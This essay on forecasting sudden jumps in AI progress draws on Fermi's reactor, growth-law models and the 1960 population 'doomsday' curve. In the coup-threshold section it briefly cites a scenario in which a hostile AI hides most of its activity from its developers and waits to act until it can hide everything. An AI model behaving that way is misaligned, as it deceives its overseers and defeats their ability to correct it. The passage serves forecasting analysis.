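Secrecy can have the same effect as a poor test. Sarma and colleagues describe a situation in which abilities grow quickly inside laboratories but spread slowly through the economy, so outsiders see little until a company deploys them. Mythos is a small example. Anthropic had an earlier internal version with cyber abilities close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but people who saw only the version that partners received in April missed that intermediate stage.

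### Smooth ability, abrupt consequences

AI's effects on the world could change abruptly even if everyone measured its abilities perfectly. In Bensinger's example, a general gains one soldier a day. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers guard the government and the larger force always wins. The general's army grows linearly, but a coup would fail on day 999 and succeed on day 1,001. An official who plotted the army's size could predict exactly when it would outnumber the guards, and would be right to expect a sudden change of government soon after.

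Real coups are less certain, but they are still sudden. Suppose the chance of success rises steadily from zero with 900 soldiers to certainty with 1,100. A general who will act once the odds reach 90 percent moves on day 1,080, and the government still falls all at once. Yudkowsky sees a similar threshold for an AI with hostile aims. If it can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its developers, it has reason to wait and act only once it is very sure it can hide everything, so a small gain in skill could produce a large change in behaviour.

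These examples assume that little happens below the threshold. A general with 500 soldiers might seize a province, which would give the government a reason to stop sending recruits. Christiano expects this sort of warning from AI, because a slightly worse version of a powerful technology usually arrives first and is usually still quite powerful. Yudkowsky answers that having most of the ideas behind a technology doesn't mean having most of its effects. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and 10 percent of its transactions. Whether AI will resemble Bitcoin depends on how its abilities turn into power, which a graph of those abilities doesn't show.

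Abrupt consequences are compatible with a smooth extrapolation. In the example, the official uses the smooth line to predict when the coup will become possible, but also has to know how many soldiers are guarding the government. Likewise, a forecaster who expects AI to have a sudden effect needs evidence about the level of ability that would trigger it, as well as a trend that shows when AI will reach that level.

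### Choosing the measure after the fact

Particular abilities can also jump while average performance rises steadily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers. Making AI models larger had not gradually improved their addition, but they became sharply better at it when people prompted them to work step by step. That jump would appear in a plot of arithmetic scores but might not be noticeable in an average over many tasks.

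This lets anyone who wants a jump construct one by choosing a convenient measure to graph. AI Impacts excluded such measures from its search. Its example was the amount of seltzer that one grocery shop delivered to a researcher's street around the time her household discovered that the shop was the cheapest. Yudkowsky and Bensinger make the opposite complaint, that anyone who wants a smooth line can find one afterwards.

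Yudkowsky's complaint grew out of an argument about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and whose abilities startled many people. Matthew Barnett, commenting on LessWrong about the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could tell from this score what the models would be able to do. Lower scores are better on this test, and the numbers gave no reason why a model at 0.80 should be useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless. Yudkowsky called the appeal to such a trend a "shell game", in which gradualists respond to jumps in visible abilities by pointing to a smooth underlying measure, then tell everyone to expect the abilities to change gradually. He thinks such trends would be useful to a person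 who had already watched AI develop on several other planets and knew which scores went with which abilities, but nobody is in that position.

Christiano answered that he was happy to name in advance trend lines that people care about, such as the number of jobs AI does or how much customers pay for it. For example, he guessed that machine translation was worth something like $100 million a year and that its value would roughly double each year as the technology improved, rather than grow tenfold. If smooth lines could be found only in hindsight, many lines that gradualists name beforehand should break, and people who doubt them should be able to win bets. Yudkowsky replied that translation might well leap into new areas without a visible leap in profits, and that he cared more about the technology than the money.

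Christiano's answer shows that gradualists don't have to choose their measures after the fact. It doesn't establish how capable an AI must be before it can take over, which is what Yudkowsky most wants to know. Yudkowsky also extrapolates straight lines for the near future, so the two had trouble finding anything to bet on. They eventually settled on whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 4 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. AI reached it in July 2025. The result counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but steadily rising scores can also cross a medal threshold, so it is clearer evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics than that there was a jump.

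The choice of measure still affects how people read new models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd noted that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's general index, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. He suspected that Anthropic's version contained more programming and multi-step tasks. A commenter replied that the outside estimates were conversions of Anthropic's scores, made so that people could compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. If so, the comparison group may explain much of the difference. Anthropic had been behind on the general index, and a company that is catching up can improve sharply on its own earlier models without getting ahead of the field.

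Different measures of the same ability can differ by more than any of these jumps. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or two and a half years of progress if horizons double every six months. A forecaster who doesn't specify the measure could therefore be wrong by years about when AI will reach a given level at work, even if the benchmark trend holds.

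### Surprise

Surprise depends on what people expected, so a discontinuity isn't always surprising. Some large steps follow data so sparse or irregular that nobody should have trusted the trend line much. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity *robust* only if it clearly departs from an established trend. Smooth growth can also surprise people who haven't been following it.

People can foresee a kind of event and still be wrong about its date or size. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called an AI-driven acceleration of this size "very unexpected" and calculated that it was five months ahead of AI 2027. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, had published that scenario, so they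 had predicted this kind of event but were surprised by how soon it came and how large it was.

A surprise doesn't contradict a smooth trend, but it limits what forecasters can claim to know about a jump. They can't call a jump unforeseeable and also predict that it will happen in 2028 and make AI ten times as capable. If they have separate reasons to expect jumps, they can still expect some kind of jump, just as an insurer with records of past fires expects more fires without knowing which houses will burn.

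Yudkowsky's point about smooth lines has the same limit. Alexander illustrates the point by extending the Penn Treebank trend to a score of 0.62 in about 2027, then adding that nobody has any idea when AI will be able to invent superweapons. That uncertainty isn't evidence that dangerous abilities will arrive early or all at once.

| Meaning of "sudden jump" | What changes abruptly | Does it contradict a smooth extrapolation? |
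|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | The level on a stated measure | Yes, if it is on the extrapolated measure and before the forecast date |
| Very fast growth | Nothing, though it may look abrupt to people who measure roughly | No, but a speed-up before the forecast date makes that date too late |
| Abrupt consequences | What AI does, or what it does to the world | No, but the forecaster must also know the level of ability that matters |
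| Surprise | What people expect | No, but nobody can claim to know in advance whatever makes it a surprise: its kind, date or size |

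## Smooth up to a threshold, then a break

In the autumn of 1942, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues at the University of Chicago used a smooth series of measurements to predict when an abrupt change would come. Their work is a counterexample to premise 2, according to which anyone who trusts a trend must expect progress to stay smooth. Fermi's team was building the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite bricks and uranium. Each new layer made the pile a little more active, and at some layer it would become able to sustain a chain reaction. They needed to know which layer that was before they reached it.

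### The multiplication factor

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other uranium atoms. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of further splittings, or fissions, that one fission causes. Each fission releases more than two neutrons on average, but many escape from the pile or are absorbed without causing another fission.

The reaction dies out if k is below 1, because each generation of fissions is smaller than the last, and grows if k is above 1. Even a tiny difference in k matters because its effect compounds. Starting from 1,000 fissions, a pile with a k of 0.9994 has about 550 in the thousandth generation and two or three in the ten-thousandth. With a k of 1.0006, it has about 1,800 and 400,000.

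A pile below the threshold still contains some neutrons, because a few uranium atoms are always splitting spontaneously. Each of these fissions starts a short chain that adds, on average,

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

fissions to the total, counting the first. That is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The activity of the pile therefore settles at a level that rises faster and faster as k approaches 1. At 1 the sum is infinite, and the pile no longer settles at all.

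Size matters because neutrons escape more easily from a small pile. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, reports that the three main arrangements of uranium and graphite would have had a k of about 1.07, 1.04 and 1.03 if infinitely large. The materials were good enough from the first layer, but the unfinished pile lost too many neutrons through its surface. Adding layers reduced the loss and raised the pile's actual k towards 1.

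### Extending Fermi's measurements to zero

Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. This activity, A, was hard to extrapolate because it would become infinite at the critical size. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, therefore tracked R²/A instead, where R is the effective radius of the pile. If the materials had been only just good enough to reach a k of 1 at infinite size, A would have grown in proportion to R² and the ratio would have stayed constant. The actual materials were better than that, so A grew faster and the ratio fell. It would reach zero at the critical size.

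The first three columns below are Fermi's figures. The fourth gives the layer at which a straight line through that row's reading and the previous one reaches zero.

| Layer | Activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 19 | 78 | 320 | 37 |
| 23 | 119 | 294 | 68 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 51 |
| 33 | 345 | 178 | 47 |
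| 36 | 470 | 149 | 51 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 | 51 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 55 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Between layers 51 and 54, for example, the ratio fell by 15.5, or about 5.2 per layer. At that rate the ratio would fall from 9.5 to zero in another 1.8 layers, just before layer 56. Fermi drew a curve through all the readings instead of using pairs, and also put the critical point at about the 56th layer. The team stopped at layer 57, where k was about 1.0006 with nothing in the pile to hold the reaction back.

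The first two predictions, 37 and 68, are nearly useless because they extend a line so far beyond the readings that small errors change the result a lot. If the ratio at layer 19 had been 6 percent higher, 340 instead of 320, the first prediction would have been 46 instead of 37. A 6 percent error at layer 54 would have moved the last prediction by only about a fifth of a layer.

The middle predictions are steadier, but most are too early because the curve flattened as it neared zero. The builders put their best materials near the centre of the pile, so there was no reason to expect a perfectly straight line. Anyone who relied on these predictions would have become careful several layers too soon, which in this case was better than too late.

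Calculations made before construction had been less accurate. Smyth reports that the pile became critical at only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The builders had put it inside a cloth tent so that they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, if the pile did not become critical. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), measurements showed before the pile was half built that it would need to be smaller than planned. Fermi knew from theory that there was a threshold, but he needed the measurements to locate it.

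Fermi also had to choose the right quantity to extend. An exponential curve through the last two readings of A gives about 35,000 counts a minute at layer 57, with no sign that the pile is about to behave differently. Plotting R²/A from the same foil measurements let him predict the break precisely. He expected a break in A because he trusted the smooth trend in R²/A, so premise 2 can't be true in general.

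### The fifty-seventh layer

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, used the pile in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI might improve abruptly. He wanted to show that a cycle, in which the same thing happens again and again, can still produce a discontinuity. One more layer of bricks, or another foot of control rod pulled out, can make the difference between a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006. If Fermi had simply assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56, Yudkowsky wrote, it would have been a bad year to be a student at the University of Chicago. (The 1.0006 is Fermi's figure. The 0.9994 seems to be its mirror image, chosen for illustration.)

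The example shows that a small change in a cause can have a large effect, but not that AI has a threshold like layer 57. One commenter on the post pointed out that Fermi had a precise mechanism, used it to make numerical predictions and confirmed them by experiment, whereas Yudkowsky had not yet offered a quantitative model of AI. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's warnings to Hanson were more like telling Fermi that something unforeseen might happen between layers 32 and 33. Such a warning might be right, but it gives no reason to worry about one layer more than another.

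Fermi could also test his theory on the way to the threshold. On 2 December his colleague George Weil pulled out the last control rod in steps. The rod carried cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, so k rose a little with each step. After each one, Fermi correctly predicted where the neutron count would level off. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another foot and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, and after 28 minutes he ordered the reaction stopped.

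### How fast the reaction grew

Fermi later recalled that "no fuses burned, no lights flashed." Yudkowsky says the neutron count doubled about every two minutes, while Fermi's report gives a doubling time of about one minute with all the cadmium out. Even at the slower rate, the count would double 14 times in 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, but people had plenty of time to push a rod back in.

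They had that time because of *delayed neutrons*. Most neutrons emerge the instant an atom splits, but about 0.65 percent of those from uranium-235 come seconds or minutes later, as the fragments decay. The pile's k was 1.0006, only 0.06 percent above the threshold. Without the delayed neutrons, k would have been below 1, so the count could grow only as fast as they arrived. If all the neutrons had been immediate, a generation would have lasted about a thousandth of a second and the count would have doubled roughly every second.

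The reaction therefore has a second threshold, at a k of about 1.0065, above which the immediate neutrons can sustain it by themselves. Nuclear weapons work far above this threshold. Fermi described the pile and the bomb as essentially the same process, one designed to run slowly and the other as fast as possible.

Close to the first threshold, growth was slower still. Smyth writes that with a rod one centimetre beyond the critical position, the neutron count took about four hours to double. Fermi found that the doubling time was inversely proportional to this distance, so two centimetres would halve it. When the pile crossed the threshold, the count stopped levelling off and began to climb, extremely slowly at first, rather than jumping. A forecaster who knows that a system has a threshold can therefore expect its behaviour to change there, but can't tell from that alone whether people will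 have hours or a fraction of a second to respond.

### What a forecaster needs to know

Forecasters can use a smooth series to predict a break if three conditions hold:

1. A theory implies that there is a threshold.
2. The quantity they extend governs whether the system crosses it.
3. They know the critical value of that quantity, or can estimate it.

The Chicago team met all three conditions. They knew that a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining when k reaches 1, that R²/A falls as a growing pile approaches that point, and that it reaches zero there. They didn't know how many layers this would take, so they extrapolated to find the number.

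Physicists at Los Alamos, where the bomb was being developed, used the same method on uranium-235. Snyder, Wilson and Woodward, in *Multiplication of Fission Neutrons in a Sphere of 25* ("25" was a code name for the material), had a theory of the critical mass but lacked accurate values for some of its constants. They also had too little uranium to build a critical sphere and measure its mass directly. So they measured how much two small spheres, 1.5 and 2 inches across, multiplied the neutrons from a source on their surface. One divided by this multiplication should reach zero at the critical size, so extrapolating it to larger spheres could give the critical mass. But the smaller sphere multiplied neutrons only 1.26 times, which gives 0.79. Because that is so far from zero, they relied more on their theory than on extrapolation, and used the measurements mainly to check the theory's constants.

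With AI, the first condition holds only in part. There is a good argument that AI could speed up the research that improves it, and Yudkowsky suggested looking at a self-improving AI from a distance and asking what its average multiplication factor is. But he also called the analogy inexact. Neutrons do the same thing in every generation, whereas nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each improvement has to be new and may be harder to find than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) still treated the returns from using intelligence to improve intelligence as a set of open questions.

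Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, proposed something like a k for AI in an interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023). Computing performance had risen about a million-fold while the number of people working to improve it rose 18-fold, or about 20 doublings of performance for a little over four doublings of labour. If AI did the work, each doubling of performance would roughly double the labour available, so the process would gain more than four doublings of labour for every one it needed. Any ratio above one would keep it accelerating.

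Shulman's ratio is well above 1, yet computing hasn't run away, because people still had to do most of the research. His ratio resembles the factor of 1.07 for an endless block of uranium and graphite, from which no neutrons can escape. The actual factor for AI also depends on how much of the research AI can do and how much still has to wait for people, experiments or new chip factories. A forecaster looking for a threshold has to track the share AI can do, and Shulman's ratio alone doesn't show how large that share must be.

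The second condition is therefore a problem for forecasts based on familiar trends. Training compute, benchmark scores and time horizons are more like a count of the layers in the pile than a direct measure of how far AI research sustains itself. Someone watching the bricklayers could have predicted when they would finish layer 57, but couldn't have told from the count alone that this layer was special. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic is closer to what a forecaster needs, because it concerns the feedback itself. But such estimates are recent and rough, and forecasters don't yet have a long series of them to extend.

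No one has a critical value for AI derived from a well-tested theory, either. Published forecasts usually choose a level, such as the automation of coding, by judgement. In 2008, a commenter defending Yudkowsky expected that leading researchers might still reasonably be unsure, not long before a takeoff, whether it was months or decades away. Fermi, by contrast, was sure with one layer left to add that his reactor would go critical.

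### Two variables or one

A reactor also differs in structure from the simplest models of self-improving AI. It has two variables: the arrangement of fuel, which sets k, and the number of neutrons, which grows or shrinks depending on k. The neutrons don't change k, at least over a short run at low power, so starting with more of them doesn't help a pile cross the threshold. A simple model of self-improvement has one variable, intelligence, which determines its own growth rate.

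Critics of the reactor analogy suggest fire as a better one. A fire needs heat to keep burning, and it also produces heat. Above a certain temperature it spreads by itself, but below that the fuel loses heat faster than it generates it, so the fire goes out when someone takes the match away. Fermi compared the chain reaction to a heap of rubbish that catches fire once enough small parts of it are hot enough to burn. In this analogy, human researchers are the match, and the threshold is the point at which AI progress would continue without them.

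Switching to a fire analogy doesn't make premise 2 hold, because fires have thresholds too, but a threshold like a fire's would be harder to find in advance. Fermi could keep the number of neutrons low while he measured how close k was to 1, and he could put the cadmium back between tests. If AI's ability both drives progress and results from it, developers can't hold one constant while they measure the other. There may also be no threshold. In some one-variable growth models, AI's contribution to research overtakes the human contribution, and progress speeds up without any sharp change.

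### Whether AI would cross slowly

Christiano objects that AI's skill at improving AI will itself rise gradually. In their discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that feedback doesn't work this way, since multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to very different outcomes. He agreed that an almost-critical nuclear pile came before the critical one, but only "one hour earlier." He thought mediocre self-improvement might come a month before great self-improvement, or perhaps only an hour.

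Christiano argued that AI progress should speed up gradually, rather than suddenly take off when some factor passes 1. He thought AI should replace people as the main source of AI progress when it becomes about as fast as they are. If people can double AI's abilities in a year, it would be strange for AI to take over only once it could double them in ten seconds, because a slower AI that could do it in six months should already have taken over. He therefore expected the doubling times to run something like a year, a year, six months, three months. His argument assumes that people use AI for research as soon as it is useful. He allowed that the takeoff could be sudden if people refused or were unable to do this, and then one day started.

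A week later, in a conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI timelines, Christiano suggested asking how long a given AI would take to reach a runaway takeoff by itself. He expected this time to fall smoothly, perhaps by half each year. Cotra pointed out that a weak enough AI might never get there, so at some point the time must drop from infinite to finite. She thought Yudkowsky expected the first finite time to be short, while Christiano expected it to be long and to keep shrinking. Christiano agreed that this was probably his main disagreement with Yudkowsky.

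The Chicago pile fits part of each view. Below the threshold the reaction would never have run away, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. Just above it, the doubling time was hours and shortened steadily as the control rod came out, which is the pattern Christiano expects. The slow stage lasts longer if the multiplication factor rises slowly after it passes 1. In Chicago, Weil controlled that rise by pulling out the rod, and the reaction couldn't raise the factor itself. AI that makes AI research more productive would raise its own factor, so the slow stage could be much shorter than it was in Chicago.

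## Trends that bend because AI speeds up AI research

This kind of feedback could also speed up progress without a sharp threshold or an outside disturbance to the trend. This bears on premise 3, that a sudden jump would break the smoothness the forecaster relies on. If the process that produced the trend also bends it upward, a forecaster who understands the process should expect the bend.

### A growth law with three regimes

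The simplest model of this feedback has one equation. Let S be the level of AI software, measured for instance by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing. Then

dS/dt = c · S^p

where dS/dt is the speed at which S rises, c is a constant, and p sets how strongly the present level affects that speed. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, c · S^(p−1), and its behaviour depends on p:

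- If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as S rises. Software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If p equals 1, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential.
- If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with S and each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is hyperbolic growth, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

The finite date follows from adding up the doublings. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the last, which corresponds to a p of about 1.32. The total time for all of them, however many there are, is

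1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 years

The last column below shows the exponential that best fits the first four rows.

| Doublings completed | Years elapsed | Level under the growth law | Level on the fitted exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 1,024 | 41 |
| 20 | 4.94 | about 1 million | 61 |
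| no limit | 5.00 | infinite | 64 |

For the first three doublings the exponential is never off by more than 9 percent, and few measurements of AI are that precise. About two and a half years later, the exponential has reached 64, while the other curve has grown without bound. This growth is very fast but not discontinuous, because the twentieth doubling, which takes about five days, follows the same equation, with the same c and p, as the doubling that took a year.

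Forecasters can use a model that reaches infinity at a finite date without believing that ability will become infinite. Toby Ord, a philosopher who analysed these models in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), isn't sure that anyone in the field believes it will. On his reading, something missing from the model must take over before that date. The model can still be useful if it fits well over a large range of ability first.

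### Why diminishing returns decide the regime

Many recent models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dS/dt = δ · L^λ · S^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working at once usually achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

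While people do the research, L is roughly the number of researchers. If that number stays fixed, β slows the growth of S. If it grows exponentially, S eventually does too, at λ/β times the workforce's growth rate. A smooth exponential trend can therefore come from a rapidly growing workforce working on increasingly difficult ideas.

Now suppose AI does all the research. The labour supply becomes the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run, which rises with the efficiency of the software. If C is the amount of computing, L equals C · S, and substituting this gives

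dS/dt = δ · C^λ · S^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth law again, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth becomes hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of the software supplies more than enough extra labour for the next.

The same r applied when people did the research, so a forecaster can estimate it from that period by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of the research workforce. The smooth part of the trend therefore provides evidence about whether the trend will bend. This is the best argument against premise 3, though it assumes that AI labour will face the same returns as human labour did.

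Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, illustrate the equation with values from earlier work, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, software reaches infinity after 19 months. They warn that this is not a forecast. Near the threshold, small changes move the end date a great deal. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before, instead of 20 percent, the doublings take ten years in total. If each is 1 percent shorter, they take a century, and if they don't get shorter, there is no end date.

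The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* mainly criticizes similar models of the whole economy for this sensitivity. Diminishing returns eventually dominate just below the critical value, while output shoots to infinity just above it, so the essay calls forecasts of explosive growth a "trivial consequence" of the assumptions. The essay is right that the result depends mostly on a single number, but whether that number is above or below 1 is an empirical question that researchers have tried to answer.

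### Two kinds of improvement

Jones's equation treats research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

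Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of them needed, and lets AI improve in two ways. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of computing does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding any AI labour. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if both improve fast enough, and the slower one limits how fast research advances.

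Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still have to do. The resulting return is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and it must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. METR's smooth trend is therefore part of the evidence for a later acceleration.

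The return for efficiency is much closer to 1. Software efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research workforce nearly 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these rates (0.92 by 0.86) gives a return of 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to support such an estimate.

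A clearer result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. But researchers disagree more about the rate of efficiency progress than about any other input. The estimates Tadepalli combines range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year.

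Some published values of r show how much this matters. Suppose AI took over all the research today and software at first kept improving 2.5-fold a year. Suppose also that computing stayed fixed, λ was 1, and capability wasn't a bottleneck.

| Value of r | Where it comes from | Level after two years (today = 1) | Level after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 4.8 | 26 |
| 1.00 | The threshold | 6.3 | 100 |
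| 1.07 | Tadepalli's central estimate | 7.1 | 240, with infinity after 17 years |
| 1.89 | Language models | 72 | infinite after 2.3 years |

The first three rows would be hard to tell apart after two years. The last row is very different, and it comes from the kind of AI that forecasters care about most.

Tadepalli's model could overestimate the acceleration because it leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be one of the largest obstacles to an explosion. It could also underestimate the acceleration. Some forecasters expect most of it to come from AI that chooses research directions better than any person, but the model treats such AI as merely more efficient.

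### Software, chips and factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips and building more chip factories. Adding each of the last two to the feedback loop makes it stronger but slower.

| Type of explosion | Work that AI automates | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
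|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | The above, plus chip research and design | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | The above, plus building and running chip factories | Years to build factories | 90% | 10²³-fold |

The estimates are rough and exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. The higher odds for chips rest on a record much like Shulman's, with about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of research inputs. The argument for factories is simpler. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, so any improvement in their design pushes the return above 1, provided raw materials don't run short.

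The table gives only limited support to someone who expects a sudden jump. The full-stack explosion is the most likely to accelerate, but it would start slowly, perhaps at the pace of 2020 to 2024, so people would have years to see it coming. A sudden jump would most likely have to come from software alone, which Forethought gives even odds of accelerating. A software explosion might also reach its limits early. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, so the trend bends upward and flattens until the chip and factory loops bend it upward again.

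Even a weak feedback loop can bend a trend temporarily. When AI first takes over research, the sudden increase in labour speeds up progress, which then slows again if r is below 1. A forecaster who sees the initial speed-up could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

### How quickly each round can go

Under the growth law, every improvement feeds back immediately, but developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time* and shows that it changes the mathematics more than one might expect.

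If a round always takes three months, only 20 rounds fit into five years. Each round can multiply ability by a huge factor, but 20 finite gains can't make ability infinite. Growth could still be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. In the worked example, the eighth doubling would take about two and a half months, which is shorter than a training run. From roughly the end of the fourth year, ability would therefore have to double more than once in a typical round. Li and colleagues likewise find that any fixed delay prevents their model from reaching infinity.

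The trend can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take one year altogether. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined a case where the rounds shrink quickly enough. If computers double in speed in two years, and researchers running on those computers then take over the work, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings, including the first, take four years.

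Ord doubts that real generation times can get close to zero. AI can take just seconds to rewrite the program that surrounds a model, but these rewrites would soon stop bringing gains without a better model. Training one takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines with a new kind could take decades. He therefore thinks it quite plausible that progress will be exponential while people do the research, then bend upward as AI shortens the generations. It would settle into a much steeper exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

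The bend in that sequence is temporary, but it could still be harmful. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did at the old pace.

Ord also argues that a few accelerating measurements can't show that a trend will reach infinity at a finite date. If a measure of AI grew 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, its growth rate could keep rising by ten points a month forever without the measure ever reaching infinity, though many people would conclude from those three months that it would. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, so forecasters who extend it have to assume that its equation keeps the same form.

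The choice of measure can also mislead forecasters. A model that did every task of the kind METR tests with perfect reliability would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning after training. Forecasts that bend the time-horizon curve upward, as AI 2027 does, therefore need other evidence that a very long horizon means superhuman ability.

### The population hyperbola

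A famous extrapolation of this kind reached its end date in November 2026. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. They suggested that crowding slows growth in most species, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural dangers and therefore grow faster. Their fitted p in the growth law was about 2.

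With that value, each doubling takes half the time remaining. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent and reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026) writes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, on the curve, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and half a year by late 2025. The formula gives almost 17 billion people for 2016, about twice as many as were alive when the final date came.

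The 1960 curve stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, but on the curve that period covers only one further doubling, from 2.8 to 5.5 billion. The population growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s. Anyone who watched only the size of the population would have noticed the curve's failure decades after the underlying process had changed.

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave reasons for confidence that AI forecasters will recognize. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also pointed out that by 1960 they had to extend the record by only 4 percent. That was true in years, but their equation implied an unlimited number of doublings in those years. The successive predictions converged because the same equation kept fitting the past, but this couldn't show that the equation would continue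 to hold. Even a correct equation doesn't guarantee a precise date. Li and colleagues show that if improvements arrive at random, the uncertainty about the date, as a share of the time left, doesn't shrink as the date approaches.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but doesn't apply to the whole paper, which ends by discussing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady by reducing the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster expected such a control to develop and never believed in the doomsday. The paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has before.

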